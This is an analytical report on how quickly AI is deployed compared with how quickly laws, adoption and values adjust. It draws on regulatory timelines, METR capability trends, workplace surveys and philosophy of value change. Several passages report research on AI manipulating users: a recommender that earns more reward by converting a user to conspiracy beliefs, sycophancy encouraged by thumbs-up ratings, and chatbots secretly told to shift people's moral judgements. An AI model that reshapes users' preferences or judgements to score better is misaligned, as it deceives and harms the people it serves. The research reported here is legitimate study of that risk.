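The 664-day figure comes from one of three examples the researchers chose to mention, and they do not give an average. That example is a section of a flood-monitoring law. The section creates research fellowships at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible subject. The second example, at 445 days, sets up AI training for government purchasing staff. The third, at 435 days, is part of a law against human trafficking. None of the three resembles the EU's rules for companies that sell AI.

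The figure also can't show how long Congress might take over a difficult law. A bill expires if Congress does not pass it within a two-year term, and its supporters then have to introduce a new one. If the count starts when a member introduces the bill, no successful bill can take much more than 730 days, even if people have campaigned for the same law for twenty years. Bills that never pass have no enactment date, so the figure leaves them out.

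Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the release of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than 100 days apart. They worry that laws aimed at old risks will miss new ones. That could happen with teams of AI agents, which only nine of the 684 documents mention as a source of risk. But many new models do not require new laws. A statute against fraud, for example, covers a scam whichever version of a chatbot wrote it.

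### Laws that already apply

Much of the law, including the law on fraud, is older than the technology it governs and applies from the first day of deployment. If a company uses software to choose whom to hire, discrimination law still covers its decisions. Consumer law still forbids the company to mislead customers, and people it injures may be able to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal used existing law to order Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

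General duties can also fill gaps in a slow regulator's work. OSHA takes years to write a standard, but American employers must keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards even where no standard exists. In 2009 OSHA cited a large retailer under this duty after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers to death.

Older laws also weaken some of the evidence that AI lacks regulation. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 AI risks that Hung and colleagues considered, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mention the sector. The researchers caution that their collection mostly leaves out general laws, and many such laws apply to finance. For example, a bank that unfairly refuses a loan may break the law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

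Older law works best when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. OSHA can enforce its general duty only against recognized hazards, so the duty can shorten the decision lag but not the recognition lag. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and the victim has to show who caused it. Negligence law already existed when the factory workers Ogburn described were injured, but it left many of them with nothing. An old law can also protect a new business from claims, as the 1996 American statute that shields online platforms does.

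In the text of the nudification ban, European Union legislators say that criminal law and people's existing rights over their image and privacy continue to apply, but that an explicit ban is urgently needed. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself may be able to sue the person who made it, if she can identify him. The ban requires the company that runs the app to prevent such images in the first place, which it can do for all its users at once.

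People also need to know that software was involved before they can complain about it. A rejected job applicant may have a good discrimination claim and never find out that a program gave her a low score. Some of the EU's newer rules could make older laws easier to use. According to the European Commission, since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels.

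## How fast does deployment move, and what slows it?

The EU took 37 months to agree on the AI Act. How far deployment gets in that time depends on which part of it one measures, and people who disagree about the pace of AI often measure different parts.

Software that looks for tumours in scans illustrates four changes that can happen at different speeds. Capability grows as researchers improve the model so that it misses fewer tumours. Release happens when a company sells it to hospitals, and take-up happens when radiologists start using it. Institutional change comes later, when hospitals train fewer radiologists and insurers change what they pay for. Any of these can happen without the next. A company may keep a good model in the laboratory for a year, and a hospital may buy software that its doctors ignore.

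Technologies become entrenched mostly through institutional change. Building a better model in a laboratory doesn't commit anyone to using it, and a company can often undo a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. But a hospital that has stopped training radiologists can't easily give up the software that replaced them. Adoption alone can also entrench a technology if people form strong habits or, as with a messaging network, use it because everyone else does.

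Harm can start long before the hospital depends on the software. A radiologist may miss a cancer in the first week of using it.

### Capability and release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by giving models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software. It rates each task by how long people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

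The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours.

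It is unclear how much of this progress carries over to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use them for training. Progress is harder to see on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

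*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The paper uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less, and critics have suggested that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Even so, such a large gap is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of an employee's working day.

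Companies now release major models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Over that period, the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about five hours to about twelve, though the uncertainty around the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too conservative. The models in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar analysis using other tasks, include four leading ones that three companies released within about six months: GPT-5 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro in November, GPT-5.2 in December and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

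Frequent releases also make evidence go out of date. Researchers who spend a year studying how a chatbot affects teenagers will probably publish after the company has replaced the chatbot several times. Some of their findings will still apply, but the company can say the new version is different, much as asbestos manufacturers said their factories had become less dusty.

### A billion users, most of them occasional

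People have adopted chatbots extremely quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and a month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

Use at work has grown more steadily. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask a representative sample of employed Americans every quarter whether they use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their job. The share who said yes was 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024, fell slightly at the end of that year, and reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

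However, people counted as AI users may use it only rarely. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports a February Gallup survey in which half of American employees said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* shows a similar pattern for work and private life combined. In May 2026, 62% of people said they used generative AI, but only a quarter of those, or about 15% of everyone, used it every day. The lab also notes that one survey found use at work falling while the others found it rising.

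Workers' adoption of generative AI is "widespread but shallow", according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. AI use did not pass 70% for any single task. People doing nearly identical work often differed in whether they used AI at all.

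Differences in use between workers suggest what slows adoption. Clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills or face privacy and compliance rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than expected. These limits may be temporary, because people who have used AI for longer also use it for more of their tasks. If learning to use AI mainly takes a one-time effort, people will keep extending it to more tasks even if the models stop improving.

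### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lags varied widely. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gave a mean of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and more than half of the variation was between technologies. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers.

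Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The lag averaged 41 years overall, but fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year figure measures how long a country takes to start using a technology, and a website can reach most countries almost at once. The figure doesn't measure how intensively people use the technology afterwards, so comparing it with ChatGPT's first few years doesn't show that AI is spreading ten times as fast as anything before it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich ones do. Chatbots have nearly eliminated the delay before first use, but the surveys of American workers suggest that the delay before intensive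 use is still substantial.

### Why diffusion might stay slow

The best-known argument that this second delay will last is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists then at Princeton. They accept that AI may eventually transform the economy as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. In a slide version of the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages that roughly match the four speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early adopters try the products, and finally people and organizations adapt to them.

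They argue that the work needed between stages slows deployment. A model that does well on a test still has to be made into a useful product, and testing the model can't establish whether the product is useful. Workers then have to find out what the product is good for. Organizations have to change their procedures and, where mistakes are dangerous, meet safety requirements. These steps depend on how quickly people learn and agree, so they don't speed up just because the model improves.

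The last stage can take decades, as it did when factories switched to electric motors. Many owners first put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. A firm that gives its employees a chatbot and changes nothing else may be doing much the same as those early owners.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this view as models have improved. In a later guide, summarized in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that even instant access to AI tools doesn't make integration quick. When METR published new results in November 2026, Kapoor said it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

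Software is the hardest test of their argument, because programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their work at almost no cost. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared the changes in their output. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

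| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, doubling the code while reviewers work the same hours would raise releases by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise them by only 26%.

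Slow uptake by users also limits deployment. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four large marketplaces that the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The study doesn't establish whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people need time to discover them. It also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a larger effect.

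### Replies to the slow view

The bottlenecks in software may already be easing. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and that agents that work alongside a programmer raised them by 20%. Newer tools also do more of the later work, such as preparing a whole pull request, and models have improved since the study appeared in May 2026. Human code review now limits releases, but it will no longer be needed if an AI system can eventually review code as reliably as a person.

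In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, because extra AI labour has sped up research about twofold without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could limit progress later. The study is good evidence against the view that bottlenecks prevent large gains everywhere, but weaker evidence about hospitals, because an AI company employs the people who know most about its models, controls its own procedures and needs no regulator's permission to change them.

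People also disagree about whether advanced AI can be developed in the lab. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* looks for the assumptions behind slow forecasts and considers what would follow if developers could not build human-level AI there. If models have to learn from long use in real workplaces, slow diffusion will also slow progress in capability. If they don't, companies could build systems that do whole jobs while most offices are still learning to use chatbots. Those systems might spread faster than chatbots because employers could use them without training their staff.

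In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now finish many long programming tasks without help, which at least partly meets that condition. But if someone installs an agent and then has to spend weeks learning what to trust it with, that would support his view.

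Both sides can accept that AI capability is growing very quickly and that most organizations have changed little so far. They disagree about whether better AI will remove the steps that people still do or produce more work that has to wait for those steps. Demirer and colleagues have found some of both.

### What a late rule finds

The speed of take-up determines how widely people are using a technology when a rule arrives. Economists often describe take-up with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Adoption rises slowly while few people know the technology, fastest when half of its eventual users have it, and slowly again as the last ones join. If adoption starts at 10% of its eventual level, the share after t years is

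a(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−kt))

where k is the speed of adoption and the 9 is the starting ratio of people who have not adopted to people who have (90 to 10). Adoption reaches 90% when that ratio has fallen from 9 to 1/9, an 81-fold fall, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k years. With k = 0.30 it takes 14.6 years, and with k = 1 it takes 4.4. The two durations come from Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, a model of how workers cope with automation.

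Suppose a rule takes effect five years after adoption reaches 10%. On the slower curve, kt is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, so adoption is by then 1/(1 + 9e^(−1.5)), or about 33%. On the faster curve, kt is 5, so adoption is 1/(1 + 9e^(−5)), or about 94%. For the faster technology to be at only 33% when the rule takes effect, the rule would have to come a year and a half after adoption reaches 10%.

The next table does the same for some of the delays in earlier sections, assuming that work on each rule begins when adoption is at 10%.

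| Time taken by the rule | Adoption, slower curve | Adoption, faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months (average EU law agreed at first reading) | 15% | 31% |
| 37 months (AI Act, proposal to final approval) | 22% | 71% |
| 5 years | 33% | 94% |
| 93 months (average OSHA standard) | 53% | Over 99% |

Adoption of generative AI in American workplaces first rose close to the faster curve or ahead of it, then slowed to about the pace of the slower one. Hardly any workers can have used generative AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a third did by the third quarter of 2024. A rise from 10% to 33% takes one and a half years on the faster curve and five on the slower one. Adoption then took 21 months to rise from 33% to 45%, which would have taken six months on the faster curve and about twenty on the slower one.

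Growth picked up again in the most recent year. The comparison also assumes that every worker will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever do, the figures since 2024 imply that adoption would take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of that group. Nobody yet knows the final share, so legislators can't tell from these figures how much time is left.

The curves also count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as a firm that has reorganized around it, though a new rule would be very expensive only for the firm. Since no task in Bick and colleagues' survey has passed 70%, a rule introduced now would affect many users, but probably few workplaces outside the software industry that could not manage without the technology.

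## Are values settled before use, or formed by it?

By the time a late rule arrives, people may have changed their minds about what they want from the technology. The three lags are defined on the assumption that they haven't. In the heater example, families in the ninth year want what they wanted in the first, to stay warm without risking a fire, so it makes sense to ask how long the product takes to give them that. But carrying a smartphone for ten years may help change how someone thinks about privacy.

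Philosophers use the term "value change" for a shift in what people value or in how they understand a value. Value change makes it harder to judge whether alignment is keeping pace with deployment, because a gap between a technology and people's values can close either when companies and governments change the technology or when people get used to it. The complaints stop in both cases, so a survey taken afterwards may not be enough to tell which happened.

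### The contraceptive pill

*Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) distinguishes descriptive accounts, which explain why people's values changed, from normative accounts, which judge whether the change was an improvement or ask whether what is really good can also change. Its main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands.

When the pill arrived there in about 1963, public morality was still conservative about sex. By 1976, 40% of women used it, and sexual morality had become far more liberal. Van de Poel thinks this change is only partly explained by the pill letting people have casual sex with little risk of pregnancy, because condoms had existed since the Middle Ages.

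Many Dutch people had already become more liberal in private before 1963, but the public norm had not changed. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives because these often failed, and the doctors did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable enough to change their minds. It was also less of a taboo, because taking it was not directly connected to having sex and some women took it for medical reasons.

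This explanation relies on the difference between what people believe is good and what they think everyone else believes. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has pointed out that a group can follow a norm that every member privately dislikes, because each expects the others to punish anyone who breaks it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for instance, surveys find low support for female genital cutting, although the practice is widespread. A technology that makes a norm easier to ignore can weaken it quickly, even if hardly anyone's private opinion changes.

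That may be why estimates of the speed of value change vary so much. Van de Poel cites Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures and thought their values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found faster shifts after a financial crisis or a pandemic. If private values take a generation to change but a public norm can change in a decade, people will sometimes credit a new technology with a change that began before anyone invented it.

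With the pill, people came to see having children as something they could plan, and became less willing to accept an accidental pregnancy. Fewer pregnancies were accidental, but a larger share of those ended in abortion, so the abortion rate hardly changed. A Dutch official in 1963 could have correctly predicted that the pill would reduce accidental pregnancies and still wrongly expected a sharp fall in abortions, because the change in values would have been hard to foresee.

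Van de Poel does not take a side on whether the sexual revolution was moral decline or moral progress. A conservative and a liberal could accept every step of the explanation and still disagree about that.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) explain how a technology can change what a value means. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools that people carry over from past experience and use to judge new situations. When a technology creates a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say why, people try the values they already have. If none quite fits, they reinterpret one or, more rarely, develop a new one.

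Google Glass, introduced in 2013, was a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection that could overlay digital information on what the wearer saw. Google had considered privacy, but only as the wearer's control over their own data, which did not protect the people the wearer was looking at. Those people couldn't tell whether the camera was recording, and they became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms.

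In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people expressed these worries. Some called Glass the end of privacy as we know it, but they still cared about privacy and began to describe it in other ways, such as being able to count on strangers not to pay close attention to them, or to let a moment pass unrecorded. Concern about control over data can't explain why some people felt uneasy sitting opposite a wearer even when the camera was off.

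Kudina and Verbeek think that studying such reactions eases the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma applies to values as well as harms, because early on nobody knows how a technology will change the standards people later use to judge it. But those standards start to shift as soon as people encounter the device, when few of them own one and the company can still redesign it. Researchers who study their reactions at that stage can anticipate some of the change from evidence instead of imagining a whole future society, an approach Kudina and Verbeek call a modest form of anticipation.

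It is also limited in what it can show. People who comment online are not a representative sample, and first reactions are a poor guide to what someone will think after ten years of living among camera glasses. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in 2015, so nobody found out whether the new ideas of privacy would have survived wide use.

New values can take much longer to form. Van de Poel and Kudina describe how the early internet encouraged people to keep everything for ever. Over about twenty years, people found that they could lose a job over an old photograph or conviction, and in 2014 the EU's highest court recognised a right to have some search results removed. The idea had a precedent in a British law of 1974, which let people stop disclosing some old convictions. Sustainability took longer still. The word dates from German forestry in 1713, but it became a general standard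 for judging technology only in the late twentieth century.

In these cases, recognition also lags because some warnings aren't convincing until people hold the value behind them. A fire investigator can warn people about a heater because everyone already objects to house fires. Before people had a concept of sustainability, an engineer could report that a mine was polluting a river but would have found it harder to explain what was wrong with an economy that depended on a thousand such mines.

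### What approval after adoption proves

Suppose camera glasses return and, after five years, most people say they don't mind them. They may have learned that the glasses do little harm, or they may have given up expecting to be left alone. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, predicted that Snap's camera glasses, Spectacles, would cause much less concern than Google Glass had. It left open whether there were good moral reasons for this or people had merely become more comfortable with being watched.

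The main objection to letting values form through use is that if a technology shapes the values by which people judge it, their approval may show only that they have adapted to it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly argued that people living in poverty or oppression may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the worry to preferences that adapt to addictive environments.

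*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a system could score higher by changing what a user wants. A recommender system, software that picks what people see next, can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But the first one also makes him a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more rounds, the system scores highest by converting him. Bob ends up satisfied, and anyone who looked only at his later ratings would conclude that the system had served him well.

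A system can shape its users' preferences without anyone intending it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is meant to satisfy. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o carried this risk, since people who get used to praise may give a thumbs-up to more of it.

Chatbots can also change people's moral judgements by arguing with them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. For four of the cases, each person then talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. For another four, the chatbot talked about something else. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the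 average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four cases did not change significantly.

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme answers also tend to drift this way when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is trying to persuade them. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements when someone tells it to, but it did not test whether ordinary use changes how people judge chatbots.

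Some changes in values never cause a public argument. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robots in emergencies, notes that such a change may quietly become part of new routines. Google Glass provoked a dispute partly because its camera was visible on the wearer's face. When a technology is less visible, people may never compare the new values with the old ones.

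Disapproval before a technology is adopted may come from unfamiliarity, just as approval afterwards may come from habit. Dewey's remark that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability" applies to both, and an opinion isn't right merely because people held it before or after adoption.

### Three standards for a settled value

One way to avoid mistaking adaptation for approval is to judge a technology by the values people held before they used it. The technology can't have shaped those values, and they can in principle be written down on the day it goes on sale. By this standard, camera glasses would have to fit the idea of privacy people had in 2012.

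But people in 2012 had little reason to think about being filmed by someone's glasses, so it may have been unclear what their values implied about it. Early values can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie initially wants and sticks to it. If Charlie begins with unhealthy ways of thinking that he endorses, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. And in the Dutch case, the standard would have meant judging the pill by a public morality that many people had already privately abandoned.

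A second standard is what people would endorse if they knew the facts and thought about them carefully. Under this standard, people can learn from using the technology. A value counts as settled when more information and reflection would no longer change it. Reaching that point may take years if a product's effects appear slowly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, turns this idea into working criteria. It counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on what the AI said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is truly their own. Simply adopting the chatbot's values doesn't qualify. The criteria are sensible, but someone who had adapted completely would also feel that their new values were their own. One partial check would be to compare the views of people who use camera glasses daily, people who gave them up and people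 who never wore them. If well-informed people in all three groups agree, habit is less likely to explain their view.

Even then, van de Poel points out that deciding what counts as being well informed and thinking carefully is itself a value judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that this standard works well for people who learn new facts but gives little guidance on those whose deeper values change.

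The third possibility is to rely on a fair procedure, such as a citizens' assembly or a parliamentary vote after public hearings. A value counts as settled when the procedure reaches a decision, and stays settled until someone properly reopens it. To test fairness, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose rules as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone choosing a rule for camera glasses would have to accept it whether they turned out to be the wearer or the stranger in the locker room.

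A procedure has the practical advantage of reaching a decision by a definite date. Britain passed its embryo law in 1990, although people still disagreed about when a person's life begins. But participants bring their existing values, including any they have adapted to the technology, and a fair vote can still produce a bad rule. If an assembly meets after nine in ten people have bought the glasses, the buyers will probably outvote the rest.

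Carroll and colleagues give some reason to doubt that any of these standards is clearly right. They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. Each rule either gave the system a reason to influence people in ways they might not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They remain hopeful because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

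A government could combine the standards by recording what people think before a launch and later asking those who have changed their minds what convinced them. It could then give both sets of answers to whoever makes the decision. This would make it harder for a company to cite approval that its own product had created, though it would not prove the decision right.

### How realists and anti-realists read the same change

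Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so even a value everyone shares can be mistaken. On this view, when Dutch beliefs about sex changed after 1963, they became either more accurate or less accurate, but the moral truth stayed the same.

Many anti-realists think values depend on people's attitudes. Van de Poel concentrates on theories that base values on desires, usually the desires people would have if they were well informed, or the desires they want to have. If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't, his craving need not count as one of his values. On such a theory, if the informed desires of the Dutch changed, what was valuable changed with them.

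Realists and desire theorists can therefore both use informed reflection as a standard. Realists treat what people would endorse on reflection as evidence of what is good, while desire theorists hold that this endorsement makes something good, so people cannot be wrong about what is good once they have fully reflected.

Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can justifiably revise when they gain new information or experience. This leaves the deeper dispute open but still allows people to learn about morality by using a technology. Van de Poel doubts that what was morally acceptable changed with the pill, because no obvious factor would have justified a change. But there seems to have been one. The pill greatly reduced the chance that sex would lead to an unwanted child, so anyone who had objected to casual sex mainly for that reason had grounds to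 reconsider and could do so without changing their underlying value, concern for the child.

### Designing for values that will move

If values will change after a technology launches, designers can't simply build in today's values. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a project on this problem and gives the example of energy and transport systems, many of which engineers designed before sustainability was a central value. Societies are now struggling to add it. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert et al., 2023) distinguishes five kinds of change that designers may face.

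| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability in energy technology |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once people living near wind turbines suffered from the noise |
| Priorities shift | Car safety, from the people inside the car towards pedestrians and cyclists |
| The meaning of a value shifts | Privacy, from having a room of one's own towards control of data |
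| The requirements shift | Hen welfare, when the EU outlawed battery cages |

Designers can foresee some changes in values. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) argues that moral change follows patterns, even though nobody can predict the details. For changes designers can't foresee, van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) proposes making technologies adaptable, flexible and robust.

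An adaptable product is one that people can alter after it is in use. Software with settings is the usual example. If users start to care more about privacy, they can turn off location tracking without buying a new phone.

AI assistants that learn about their users need a different kind of adaptability. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values are trying to keep up with changing social conditions. The person has an assistant that has learned their past values and tends to draw them back towards those. In the long run, the person's values trail behind conditions by

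lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where v is the speed at which conditions change, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of them. Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With α and λ both at 0.1, the model's default, the assistant doubles the lag. If it updates five times as fast, the lag is only 20% longer than it would be without an assistant, but if it updates five times as slowly, the lag is six times as long. At the extreme, the feedback between person and assistant can fix opinions in place.

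This is a mathematical model, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant. It assumes that some set of values fits current conditions best and that people do better by following it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary. An assistant that updates quickly will adapt to its user's new values as readily when they are bad as when they are good, so adaptability does not answer the objection about adapted preferences.

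A flexible product stays the same, but people can use it in different ways. Van der Weij and colleagues mention a thermostat that people can adjust by hand instead of letting it run automatically. A household that comes to care more about saving energy than about warm bedrooms can turn it down without any change from the manufacturer.

A robust design remains good enough even if people come to rank or understand their values differently. For example, a farmer who installed hen cages that just met the 1988 space requirement had to replace them when the EU banned that type of cage. A roomy barn without cages would have cost more at first but needed far fewer changes later.

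Van der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that people might come to hold and choosing the design that scores best on average. But the design with the best average can still be bad under one of those sets. Suppose a doorbell camera that records everything scores 10 out of 10 if people care most about security, 8 if they care most about convenience and 3 if they care most about the privacy of passers-by. A camera that records only when someone rings scores 6, 7 and 7. The first has the higher average, 7 against about 6.7, but a designer who wants something good enough under any of these values should choose the second.

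The strategies can also conflict. Engineers sometimes make a product sturdier by leaving users fewer ways to alter it, which makes it harder to adapt. The strategies also take time. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel worries that competition is driving companies to develop generative AI so fast that they hardly have time to think about current values, let alone future ones.

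### When disagreement lasts

Some values may never settle. Van de Poel and Kudina think the process Dewey described is probably endless, because each solution can create new situations that people have to work out. They also note that two readings of a value can persist side by side, as when some people think justice means equal shares and others think it means shares according to need. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* describes how such change can lead to polarization between people with incompatible values.

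Agreement is not always a good sign. Van de Poel discusses a proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which people who care about one another adjust their desires until everyone wants the same thing. This can work well if everyone is considerate, but if one person cares only about himself, the others may end up wanting whatever he wants. A company that never compromises could have a similar effect on its customers.

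It helps to know whether people disagree about facts or about values. British support for embryo research rose when people heard about its possible medical benefits, but those benefits would not have persuaded someone who believed that an embryo is a person from conception. A government that waits for everyone to agree on a question like that may wait forever, and meanwhile the people who build and sell the technology will in effect decide it.

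The decision lag doesn't have to last that long, because it ends with a binding response, which people can support for different reasons. People may never agree on whether a stranger should be free to film them in the street. But nearly all of them would accept a rule against wearing camera glasses in a locker room, and a legislature could pass that rule while the argument about the street continues.

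## What goes wrong when deployment comes first?

While officials work on a rule for a new technology, people keep buying it, and some of them may get hurt. The technology also becomes harder to change, and the institutions that help people adjust may run out of capacity. Early versions may also influence the opinions people later rely on when they decide what to do about the technology.

### Harm while a rule is on its way

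Suppose 100 million people will eventually use a product with a hidden fault, and 10 million already do when a government starts work on a rule that takes five years. The harm depends on how long people use the product in total before the rule arrives. With the S-shaped adoption curve used earlier, the total after T years, as a multiple of the eventual number of users, is

exposure = (1/k) × ln[(9 + e^(kT)) / 10]

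Over a five-year delay, people accumulate about 100 million person-years of use at the slower speed (k = 0.30) and about 276 million at the faster speed (k = 1). If the fault injures one person in every 10,000 person-years, it injures about 10,000 people during the delay at the slower speed and about 27,600 at the faster speed.

This assumes that injuries stop when use stops. Asbestos injuries continued for decades afterward, so those known on the day of a ban were a small part of the total.

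### How a technology becomes hard to change

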